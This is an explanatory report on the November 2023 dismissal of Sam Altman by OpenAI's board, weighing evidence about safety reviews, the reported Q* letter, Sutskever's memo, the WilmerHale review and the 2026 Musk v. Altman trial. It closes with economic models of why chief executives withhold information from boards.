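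In an OpenAI statement quoted by Slashdot, Taylor said the independent review had found that the decision to dismiss Altman "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". The testimony largely supports him. Campbell thought that the model in India posed no huge risk, and Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". But McCauley's account is roughly that the board stopped trusting what it heard about safety reviews, without believing that any particular model was dangerous.

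### How strong is the evidence?

Few of the underlying documents are public. Those that are include Microsoft's description of the DSB and the parts of Sutskever's memo that lawyers read out in his deposition. The DSB's approvals and the minutes of the directors' meetings are not public, but they would probably settle several of the points below.

| Claim | Main evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
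| The DSB was meant to review models that crossed a capability threshold before their release | Microsoft's own description | Documented |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the DSB had reviewed it | Campbell's testimony; Kokotajlo's account; a confirmation by Microsoft that Madhyamam reported | Well supported, though Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 |
| Altman did not tell the directors about the test in India | Reporting by Hagey and The New Yorker | Credible, but it is unclear when he learned of it himself |
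| A director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it | Labenz | One person's word |
| Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three features when it had approved one | Hagey's reporting | Probably one person's word, Toner's |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's testimony; her screenshots in Sutskever's memo | One person's word, but under oath |
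| Altman knew that this was false | Murati's and Sutskever's interpretation | Disputed; Altman has denied trying to deceive the board |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Molo's question to Schizer | Contradicted by Murati |

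## Did staff warn the board about a breakthrough called Q*?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released to the public, so the directors' complaints about them concern how late they heard things and from whom. Q* was a research project inside OpenAI with no product attached. Outsiders first heard of it on 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, when Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a dangerous discovery before it dismissed him. The project was real, but the letter has never become public, and people close to the board soon denied that the directors had received one.

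### What Reuters reported

Two unnamed people "familiar with the matter" told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful AI discovery, which the researchers said could threaten humanity (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*). The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances that led the board to dismiss Altman. In a later version, Reuters added that the list included concerns about commercializing advances before understanding their consequences.

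Reuters acknowledged that its reporters had not seen the letter and that the people who supposedly wrote it had not responded to them. The sources did not say which dangers the letter described. The claims about what Q* could do came from one person, and Reuters could not verify them. Several sources confirmed that OpenAI had merged two groups, Code Gen and Math Gen, into an "AI scientist" team. One of them said the team was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models so that the models could eventually do scientific work.

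Reuters also changed its account as the day went on. The Indian broadcaster NDTV still carries what seems to be the earliest Reuters text.

| Version | What the researchers did | The letter's role in the dismissal | What OpenAI reportedly told staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | "Sent" the board a letter | "A catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | Murati said a letter about Q* had "precipitated the board's actions" |
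| Second | "Sent" the board a letter | "A key development" before the dismissal | Murati mentioned Q* and said that the board had been sent a letter |
| Later | "Wrote" a letter to the board | The letter and the algorithm were "key developments" before the dismissal | OpenAI acknowledged Q* and a letter to the board |

According to the newsletter Synthedia, Reuters first published the story at about 3 pm California time. Radio New Zealand's copy, time-stamped less than five hours later, already opens with the milder wording. News agencies often revise a story when a company responds, and OpenAI responded after the first version came out. But the revisions removed both the claim that the letter caused the dismissal and the only sentence that said outright that the letter was about Q*. The later version still mentions the letter and a project called Q*, but readers have to infer the connection.

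Hetzner (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that staff had told directors in the letter about Q* solving grade-school mathematics. Reuters had not reported that this was in the letter.

Murati's message may not independently confirm the letter, although it looks like the best evidence because it came from the company. Reuters says the message followed its request for comment. According to OpenAI, Murati told employees what the media were about to report and did not comment on whether it was accurate. She may have heard about the letter from Reuters and passed the claim on to staff, and someone may then have quoted her message back to Reuters as an acknowledgment. The full message would settle this, but it isn't public.

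### What Q* could do

The source told Reuters that Q\*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level. According to *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* (2023), the technology news site *The Information* had reported the same day that the model could solve problems "that it hadn't seen before".

Mathematical ability is more significant in a language model than in a pocket calculator, which follows fixed rules and needs someone to work out what to type into it. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next. Hetzner quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, who called such systems "probabilistic engines designed to spit out what seems plausible". Several continuations of an essay may be acceptable, but a mathematical problem usually has one right answer, and a plausible wrong step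 early on spoils everything after it. If a model consistently solves unfamiliar problems, it is probably doing something closer to reasoning than to recalling its training data.

According to Reuters' source, Q*'s results on school problems made researchers very optimistic about what it would do in future. Some thought it could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The difficulty of the problems was not what impressed people, since GPT-4 could already answer many school problems.

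Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name, though a code name is weak evidence. Q-learning is an established technique in which a system learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Q* is the standard symbol for that expected reward when the system always makes the best choice afterwards. The name also resembles A* ("A-star"), an algorithm that finds the shortest route through a network by exploring the most promising paths first. Several people therefore made an educated guess that OpenAI had combined a language model with some kind of search. Such a system would generate several possible next steps in a solution, score them and continue from the best one. Mathematics would be a natural place to start, because a computer can check the final answer and reward the system when it is correct.

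Altman may have referred to the same work the day before his dismissal. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco, he said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently "just in the last couple weeks", he had been in the room when "we sort of push the veil of ignorance back". He did not name a project, so Hetzner's suggestion that he may have meant Q* is an inference.

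Later reporting connects Q* to what OpenAI now calls reasoning models. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a project code-named Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, and press reports identified it as the result of Strawberry. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem in steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. If these reports are right, the researchers who were excited in 2023 had good reason to be, but that doesn't mean the early version was dangerous. Two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic in 2023 that they doubted it was the kind of breakthrough that should make anyone fear for humanity.

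### The denials

The first denial came within a day. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that OpenAI's research progress played no role in the dismissal. The article went too far in saying that OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton had "refuted" the report about Murati's message. Bolton said only that Murati had not commented on the accuracy of the media reports, which leaves open whether there was a letter.

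A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news site, that the board had not received a letter and that it wasn't clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. The Messenger's report brings the denials to two or three people, depending on whether The Verge's source was one of them. All of these people are anonymous, so how they could know matters more than how many there are. People familiar with the board's thinking are better placed than most employees to say what directors received, though even they might not know about an email to a single director.

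An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions, which comes close to confirming that some researchers had concerns. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said that the board had not acted over a specific safety issue. But he reportedly could not get the board's detailed reasoning in writing, so he may only have been repeating what the directors told him.

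The Verge asked Altman and Murati about the episode soon after his return, in an interview reproduced in *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”*. Murati said that "this has nothing to do with safety". Asked about Q*, Altman said, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." Calling it a leak implies that the project existed, but he said nothing about the letter. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 what Q* was, he replied, "We are not ready to talk about that," according to Futurism.

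Toner's accounts of the firing have been consistent. When she left the board in November 2023, she wrote that the directors had not acted out of a desire to slow down OpenAI's work. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reported that she told The Wall Street Journal the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety. On the 2024 podcast, she disputed the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board. She testified in Musk v. Altman that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

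On its own, that last answer would fit Reuters' report, which described the letter as one grievance among several, but her earlier statements are harder to reconcile with the report.

Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The Information credited him with the advance behind Q*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. If that is right, he would have known about it without a letter. In his 2025 deposition, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became the case after the departures of early 2023. His stated reasons concerned Altman's honesty and the way he managed people, and nothing in this account requires a discovery in the fall of 2023.

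### Is the letter among the trial exhibits?

Musk v. Altman made many internal documents public, but journalists have not described any letter about Q* among them. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists exhibits from the first days of the trial, mostly about OpenAI's founding, Musk's donations and his quarrels with the other founders. Robertson and colleagues' live coverage of Toner's testimony does not mention the letter either.

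On 6 May 2026 the defense introduced a mass-signed letter to the board, dated November 2023, in which OpenAI employees demanded that the directors resign and threatened to leave for Microsoft. They wrote it after the dismissal to protest the board's decision. This letter is separate from the reported warning about Q*, though the two are easy to confuse.

Musk had good reason to look for the Q* letter. A few days after Altman's dismissal, he wrote on X, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). A written warning from OpenAI's own researchers would have helped him argue that the company had abandoned its mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath and obtained the 52-page memo Sutskever had written about Altman. If they had also found a staff letter, they would probably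 have used it.

Still, its absence is weak evidence. Lawyers on both sides chose their exhibits for a dispute over a charitable trust, not to explain the dismissal. The newsletter Sources reported that only parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley became public.

Sutskever's deposition also shows how easily a document can be missing from the evidence in such a case. He had sent the board a second memo, which criticized Brockman, but Musk's lawyers did not have it. Sutskever's lawyer said this was because they had never asked for it, which they disputed. Sutskever had sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. Researchers who also feared leaks could have done the same and left no copy.

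### Which account is most likely?

Two people told experienced Reuters reporters that a letter reached the board and contributed to the dismissal. The story had some details right, including the name of a secret project that Altman later all but confirmed. The timing also fits, if Altman's remark at the summit was about Q*. But the sources could easily have been right about the project and wrong about what the directors received or why they acted. Reuters dropped its strongest wording within hours. Nobody is publicly known to have written the letter, although several former employees have since openly criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

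The former directors' behavior also counts against this account. In November 2023 the press, investors and nearly all of the staff were demanding a better explanation for the dismissal. A letter from OpenAI's researchers warning of a threat to humanity would have provided one, yet people close to the board denied that it existed. Reasons to keep quiet, such as confidentiality or a fear of looking alarmist, could explain a refusal to comment, but they don't explain a denial that weakened the board's position.

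A second, quite plausible account is that some letter or message existed but did not drive the decision. Employees did take concerns to directors informally; one asked McCauley about Microsoft's test in India. The spokesperson's quote in The Atlantic suggests that some researchers were worried. Perhaps several of them drafted a letter and never sent it, which would fit Reuters' change from "sent" to "wrote", or perhaps one of them emailed a director. But this account is almost impossible to disprove, because so many things would count as a message, and there is no direct evidence for any particular one.

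The remaining possibility is that no such letter reached the board. The people closest to the directors said this, and it fits Toner's and Sutskever's statements. Reuters' sources may have made an honest mistake. Sutskever, a senior researcher, had sent the independent directors a long, secret memo before the dismissal. Employees who knew only that someone in research had written to the board, and who also knew about the excitement over Q*, could have assumed that the memo was about Q*. That is speculation, and it doesn't explain why Reuters' sources spoke of several authors.

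The evidence modestly favors the view that the board received no such letter, but the denials are anonymous and may not cover a smaller, private warning. It is much clearer that Q* was not the main reason for the dismissal. Every named insider who has explained the decision has given other reasons, some of them under oath, and WilmerHale's review reached a similar conclusion about the board's motives.

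### Did the directors know about Q* at all?

The directors could have known about the research even if staff never sent a letter. Sutskever certainly knew if he led it, and Altman and Brockman very probably did, since they ran the company. There is no public evidence on whether D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner knew. Sutskever was talking to all three that fall and could have mentioned Q* in passing, or management could have briefed them. They could also have first read about it on 22 November, when the public did.

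Whether the board knew about Q* mattered because the board had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Some of the company's researchers thought Q* might be a step towards AGI, even though it was still doing grade-school mathematics.

People outside OpenAI had no way to check what Q* was or whether the independent directors had been told about it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had mocked the fear of AI, asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" Even Musk, who had helped recruit Sutskever to OpenAI, publicly asked the same question. For the roughly ten months between the Reuters report and the release of o1, outsiders had to rely on leaks because executives declined to answer.

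## How did directors come to distrust what they were told?

Whether or not OpenAI's researchers ever wrote to the board about Q*, the independent directors received a long written warning from Sutskever about Altman in the fall of 2023. On the first page, Sutskever accused the chief executive of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

Until then the directors had depended mainly on Altman and Brockman for news of the company. Now two other senior people, Sutskever and Murati, were giving them information without Altman's knowledge.

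### From Murati to Sutskever to the board

Murati had first taken her complaints to Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints that she wrote in September 2022 and apparently shared with him. She objected to "constant panic around our projects" and to changing priorities, and she asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others. She also confided in Sutskever, who testified that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

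Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner dates the start of the dismissal to a conversation in which Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. He went on to talk to all three independent directors. At some point one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots.

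Most or all of the material in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. It included her written criticism of Altman and, he thought, some text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever arranged it into 52 pages, hoping to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, but his deposition suggests that this account conflated his deliberation with his work on the memo. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he compiled the memo after the directors asked for it.

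Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks in general.

Judging by the parts that lawyers read out, the memo was mostly about management, apart from a section on GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. In a more typical complaint, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied in an episode involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. Sutskever explained in the deposition that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

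These quarrels were relevant to the board, even if they seem petty, because Sutskever and Murati worked with Altman every day. If even they could not get a consistent account from him, directors who gave OpenAI a few hours a week had little chance of getting one. At the trial, Sutskever said that a company can't reach "any grand goal" when its executives lack correct information, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

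### What else did Altman allegedly leave out?

The directors had reasons of their own to distrust Altman before they read the memo. They had learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it happened, and Toner believed that Altman had misinformed them about safety reviews. Three other complaints concerned his financial interests and his dealings with the board.

The best-known example is the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) noted that he had given up control of it only the month before. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Field and Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner, in her deposition, gave the fund as the main reason for the dismissal. That probably overstates the fund's role, since she testified that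 there was no single cause.

Altman testified that he had "temporarily" been the fund's general partner, the party that legally controls a fund. He said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the position to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences. Lopatto and Field also reported that he said he never received any money from the fund.

This may well explain why Altman held the position. If he earned nothing from it, the financial conflict was smaller than the word "owned" implies. But Toner's complaint was that the directors didn't know, and Altman could easily have told them about an innocent arrangement. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman of a similar omission in 2023, when Altman told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI but didn't mention an indirect interest through another company.

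McCauley's complaint was broader. TechCrunch reported her testimony that directors worried about how little Altman disclosed about his conflicts of interest. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed them and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. The evidence supports him on Helion, since the board knew about his stake. Zilis objected mainly to betting on a technology that did not yet work.

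The third complaint grew out of Toner's October 2023 paper, which implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. According to the testimony, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, but McCauley said she had never suggested it. Sutskever would have been receptive, because he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and had at one point told Altman that he supported removing Toner.

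The directors could check this claim without relying on screenshots. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said, so they could establish the discrepancy by talking to each other. Altman could still have misread one of McCauley's remarks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he denied misleading anyone at the company and attributed the whole conflict with the board to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust". None of the trial coverage includes a specific response from him about McCauley.

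If Altman did invent her view, that was arguably worse than leaving ChatGPT out of a briefing. The directors could oversee him only if they could talk frankly among themselves, and he would have been giving one director false information about another to get a third removed.

### Why did so few people believe the board?

On 16 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day. He testified that they said only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain why. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop.

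On the Sunday after Altman's dismissal, the board issued a second statement blaming his "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". Like the first, it gave no example. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

The directors had complained for a year about what Altman kept from them, but they now left employees and investors in a similar position. The directors had read 52 pages of evidence, while employees and investors had read only two short statements and had a weekend to decide whether to trust four people they rarely dealt with over a chief executive they knew.

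More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They complained about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". They also had money at stake, because the dismissal came during a tender offer in which employees could sell their OpenAI shares, so a fuller explanation might not have won them over. Sutskever had badly misjudged the staff, whom he had expected not to "feel strongly either way".

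Murati was the first to sign the letter. In text messages that weekend, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, so she was one of the few people outside the board who had heard its case, much of which had come from her. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team this, and that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind".

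Murati's explanation is that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing. She also thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could believe both that Altman was a bad manager and that the board had removed him badly. Still, she was unusually well placed to make the firing more transparent. According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she did not want the interim job unless they could "legitimize" the decision, and she did not seem to realize that her own support would have helped.

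Toner also said a lawyer told her that the decision might cause OpenAI to collapse and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once, according to Fortune (2023). She answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered her saying something like this to the executives, and he disagreed. Her point is defensible because the directors' duty was to the mission, but people who had seen none of the evidence could easily have taken it to mean that she did not care what happened to them.

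Sutskever then signed the employees' letter himself. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he testified he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman agreed to return on condition that the old board leave and the new one be "stable" and willing to "work with me".

### How carefully had the directors checked?

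Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, later criticized how the board carried it out. In his deposition, he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". At the trial, he said the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

Sutskever's own memo was part of the problem. In it he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a startup investor Altman once ran, for similar behavior. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked where this came from, the source was Murati, who had told Sutskever about a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The claim reached the directors through at least three people, all of whom may not have seen what happened.

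Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know if anyone had done so and could not remember the directors discussing it. When Eddy asked why he had not approached those colleagues himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He later said that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation, which applies to the directors who used the memo as much as to Sutskever, who wrote it.

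Toner's testimony confirms much of this. The directors did not let Altman or Brockman give their side, did not look at their personnel files, and did not consult Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Microsoft had no vote, and asking it for advice would probably have ended the plan. A board may also dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, without meeting a prosecutor's standard of proof. The directors also had evidence besides the memo. Toner said the board's own conversations with Murati were "a significant factor", and the directors knew firsthand about ChatGPT's launch and the dispute over Toner's paper.

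The four directors also had a reason to hurry. They needed all four of their votes for a majority on the six-member board, and each additional interview made it more likely that Altman would find out and win one of them back. Sutskever changed his mind within days of the firing, which suggests that this fear was realistic.

But the directors' fear does not excuse their failure to give Altman a hearing. Once they had agreed on a decision in principle, they could have questioned him, even if only for a day. He might have had a good answer about the startup fund. If he had not, they could have shown the staff his reply instead of a phrase that nobody could test. They could also have asked an outside law firm to check the memo before acting on it. OpenAI hired one three weeks later, after most of the people who made the decision had left.

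### What did WilmerHale find?

Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, formed the committee that oversaw the review. OpenAI announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. Over three months, the firm's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with Sutskever and with former directors and executives.

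OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, on 8 March 2024. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but had not conducted a full inquiry, warned the people most affected or let Altman respond. It also found that they had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

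Both sides could find support in this. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, and the directors' critics could point to the missing inquiry. However, the summary gives much less information about candor than it first appears to. WilmerHale found that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", so the directors had honestly stated why they fired Altman, but they could still have been wrong about him.

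The summary contains no finding on whether Altman ever gave the board false or incomplete information. It does not mention ChatGPT, the startup fund or the argument over Toner's paper. The phrase "did not mandate removal" does not settle the question either, because Altman could have misled the board to a degree that did not require his removal.

OpenAI has not published WilmerHale's full findings, so outsiders cannot check them. Even their form is unclear, since OODA Loop reported that the lawyers had submitted a report, while OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings for the committee. Zilis testified that what troubled her "more than anything else" about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened. She is Musk's ally, but the problem is clear without relying on her testimony. OpenAI may have good reasons to protect the employees who spoke to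 its lawyers, but it could have removed their names and still said whether Altman had told the board about the startup fund.

There is also a question about who commissioned the review. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Molo showed the jury text messages from the weekend after the firing, in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed who should sit on a new board. Taylor, who was one of the candidates, then became chair and helped oversee the inquiry into Altman. Altman answered that he had needed reassurance before he could return, and that the old board had made the appointments. The old board did formally make them, but the company was close to collapse at the time.

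None of this shows that the review was biased, and reviewers intent on a whitewash would hardly have vouched for the old board's announcement. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he was too removed from the review to judge it. Some evidence also favors Altman. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, was still a director when Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". D'Angelo has not publicly explained what changed, and he may have been thinking more about the company's stability than about Altman's candor.

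### Two boards, two descriptions of Altman

When Toner and McCauley joined the board, they thought OpenAI's structure might become a model for other AI companies. On 26 May 2024, they concluded in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that such self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. At the trial two years later, McCauley similarly said it was "very suboptimal" for decisions affecting the public good to come down to one chief executive.

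Taylor and Summers replied that Altman was "highly forthcoming", based on six months of "nearly daily contact" with the company. They also regretted that Toner kept returning to matters WilmerHale had already examined. This objection would be stronger if readers could see WilmerHale's findings.

The new directors' praise of Altman need not contradict the earlier directors' account, because a chief executive who has just lost his job for a lack of candor has good reason to be careful with the next board. The new directors also had near-daily contact with him, much more than the 2023 directors had. Altman may have treated the two boards differently, or the new directors may have asked more questions.

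A director's impression of candor is weak evidence, because a director can't notice an omission if nobody has mentioned what was left out. The 2023 board learned of Microsoft's test in India because an employee happened to ask McCauley about it. Before that conversation, she might have called Altman forthcoming too. Taylor and Summers could say that they had caught no omissions in six months, which is some evidence of candor, but the earlier directors took years to collect their examples.

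Taylor testified in court in May 2026 that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members". He gave the example of a 2024 deal with Reddit. Altman owns a stake in Reddit and recused himself from approving the deal. Taylor had chaired the board for two and a half years by then, and he was speaking as a witness, so his testimony deserves more weight than the letter, but he was also defending his own decision to keep Altman. Murati, who stayed at OpenAI for a while after Altman's dismissal, testified that he kept telling people what they wanted to hear. She was describing how he managed his staff, and may have known little about how he treated the new board.

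### What did the 2026 verdict decide?

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors in Musk v. Altman found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she agreed at once and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The jurors had to decide the deadline question first and never reached the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. They did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors, though the quick verdict made it look as if they had fully cleared him.

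A verdict on the merits might not have settled the matter either. Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had misused his donations. Altman's dealings with the 2023 board were used mainly as evidence about his character, and when Molo listed the people who had called Altman a liar, the judge eventually told him to move on. Jurors could have believed all of Toner's testimony and still ruled for OpenAI, for instance because they thought Musk had attached no conditions to his money. They could also have ruled for Musk while thinking the board had mishandled the firing.

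Before the trial, most of the former directors' accusations rested on interviews, articles and anonymous sources. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever repeated the main ones under oath in testimony for the trial. Altman, also under oath, denied that he had tried to deceive anyone and refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

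## Why do directors know less than executives, and what can they demand?

The court in Musk v. Altman never decided whether Altman had misled the 2023 board. Even a scrupulous chief executive would have had some reason to tell that board less than it wanted to know, because the directors could overrule or dismiss him, and anything he told them about a new model might help them do so. Economists have a theory of this problem. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, gives directors strong rights to information.

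### Why would an executive keep quiet?

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models the problem as a game between a chief executive and a board that both advises and monitors him. Monitoring in this model means taking a decision away from him. The board does both jobs better when it knows more about the company, but it depends on the executive for much of that knowledge.

The game begins when shareholders choose how independent the board will be. The company must then pick one of many projects, and the executive learns something about which would work. Sometimes the board learns this too. If it doesn't, the executive decides whether to share the information. The directors do their own research and choose how closely to monitor him. If their monitoring succeeds, they impose the project they prefer; otherwise, the executive chooses after hearing their advice, which they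 may slant to bring his choice closer to theirs.

The executive welcomes advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the choice to him. He dislikes losing control, partly for its own sake and partly because his subordinates may respect him less if the board overrules him. When he shares what he knows, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for the directors to take over. Adams and Ferreira assume that independent directors monitor more closely because their careers don't depend on him, so he stops sharing once the board passes a certain level of independence.

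They therefore concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because the executive will talk to it. Another solution is to have two boards, as companies in several European countries do, so that the executive can seek advice from one without giving the other a reason to interfere. The case for friendlier boards was awkward because American lawmakers and stock exchanges had recently responded to corporate scandals by giving independent directors a larger role.

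A friendly board would have been a poor solution for OpenAI because its nonprofit had no shareholders to benefit from better business advice, and its founders had wanted a board that could put the mission ahead of profit. Altman may also have expected little from the directors' advice, since he later said that the board lacked experience. An executive who doesn't value the advice has even less reason to share information with a strict board.

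The model also leaves out insiders like Sutskever, who could tell the directors things that Altman had not. Adams and Ferreira point to work by another economist, Raheja, on boards that get information from such insiders. Sutskever was on OpenAI's board throughout, but by his own account he did not often deal with Toner or McCauley in 2023.

### A worked example

Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to tell the board about a new model. The numbers here are purely illustrative. If he tells the board, he gets advice worth 10 to him, but the board will block the project with probability *q*, and he loses 25 if it does. On average he gains 10 − 25*q* by telling the board and nothing by staying silent, so he tells it only if *q* is below 0.4.

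Executives will tell a board about the project if the board has a 30 percent chance of blocking it, but not if the chance is 60 percent, so the stricter board cannot block it.

Silence carries a risk of its own, because the directors may find out. Call the probability of that *d* and the cost to the executive *F*, which could be anything from an unpleasant meeting to his job. Staying silent now costs him *dF* on average, so telling the board pays if

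10 + *dF* > 25*q*.

With the stricter board, *q* is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 15, so *dF* must exceed 5. If he would lose 20 by being found out, he will tell the board only if the chance of discovery is above one in four. The table applies these numbers to three kinds of project.

| Project | Chance of discovery | Average result of telling the board | Average result of silence | Better for the executive |
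|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public launch | 1 | −5 | −20 | Tell |
| An internal model that many employees use | 0.4 | −5 | −8 | Tell |
| An internal model known to a small team | 0.1 | −5 | −2 | Stay silent |

Only the chance of discovery changes from row to row, because directors can see a public launch but may not hear about an unreleased model. The executive therefore has the least incentive to tell directors about the models they are least likely to discover themselves.

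Directors are also more likely to discover an internal model if employees feel free to tell them about it. The 2023 board learned of Microsoft's test in India because someone took McCauley aside after a meeting.

An executive who is certain to be found out will still stay silent if the directors do little about it. If *F* is only 4, he does better to say nothing until the launch, when it is too late for the board to block it. According to Zilis, the directors were extremely concerned after ChatGPT came out, but no penalty for Altman at that time is publicly known. A year later they fired him, the heaviest penalty they had, but the firing was reversed in less than two weeks and three of them lost their seats as a result. Future executives could reasonably conclude that a board's threats are hard to carry out.

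The example assumes that the executive weighs the consequences of withholding information, but the evidence about ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's managers didn't expect the launch to matter. When an executive forgets to mention something, a heavier penalty would help only if it made him more careful.

### What do boards see in practice?

Researchers rarely see what happens in boardrooms, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. In 99 percent of the matters discussed, the directors had only one option to consider. They disagreed with the chief executive 3.3 percent of the time and asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of the matters.

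In 63 percent of meetings, these boards asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's position at least once. But they mostly reacted to what management brought them, and minutes can't show what management left out. Companies partly owned by a government may also run their boards more formally than a young technology company does.

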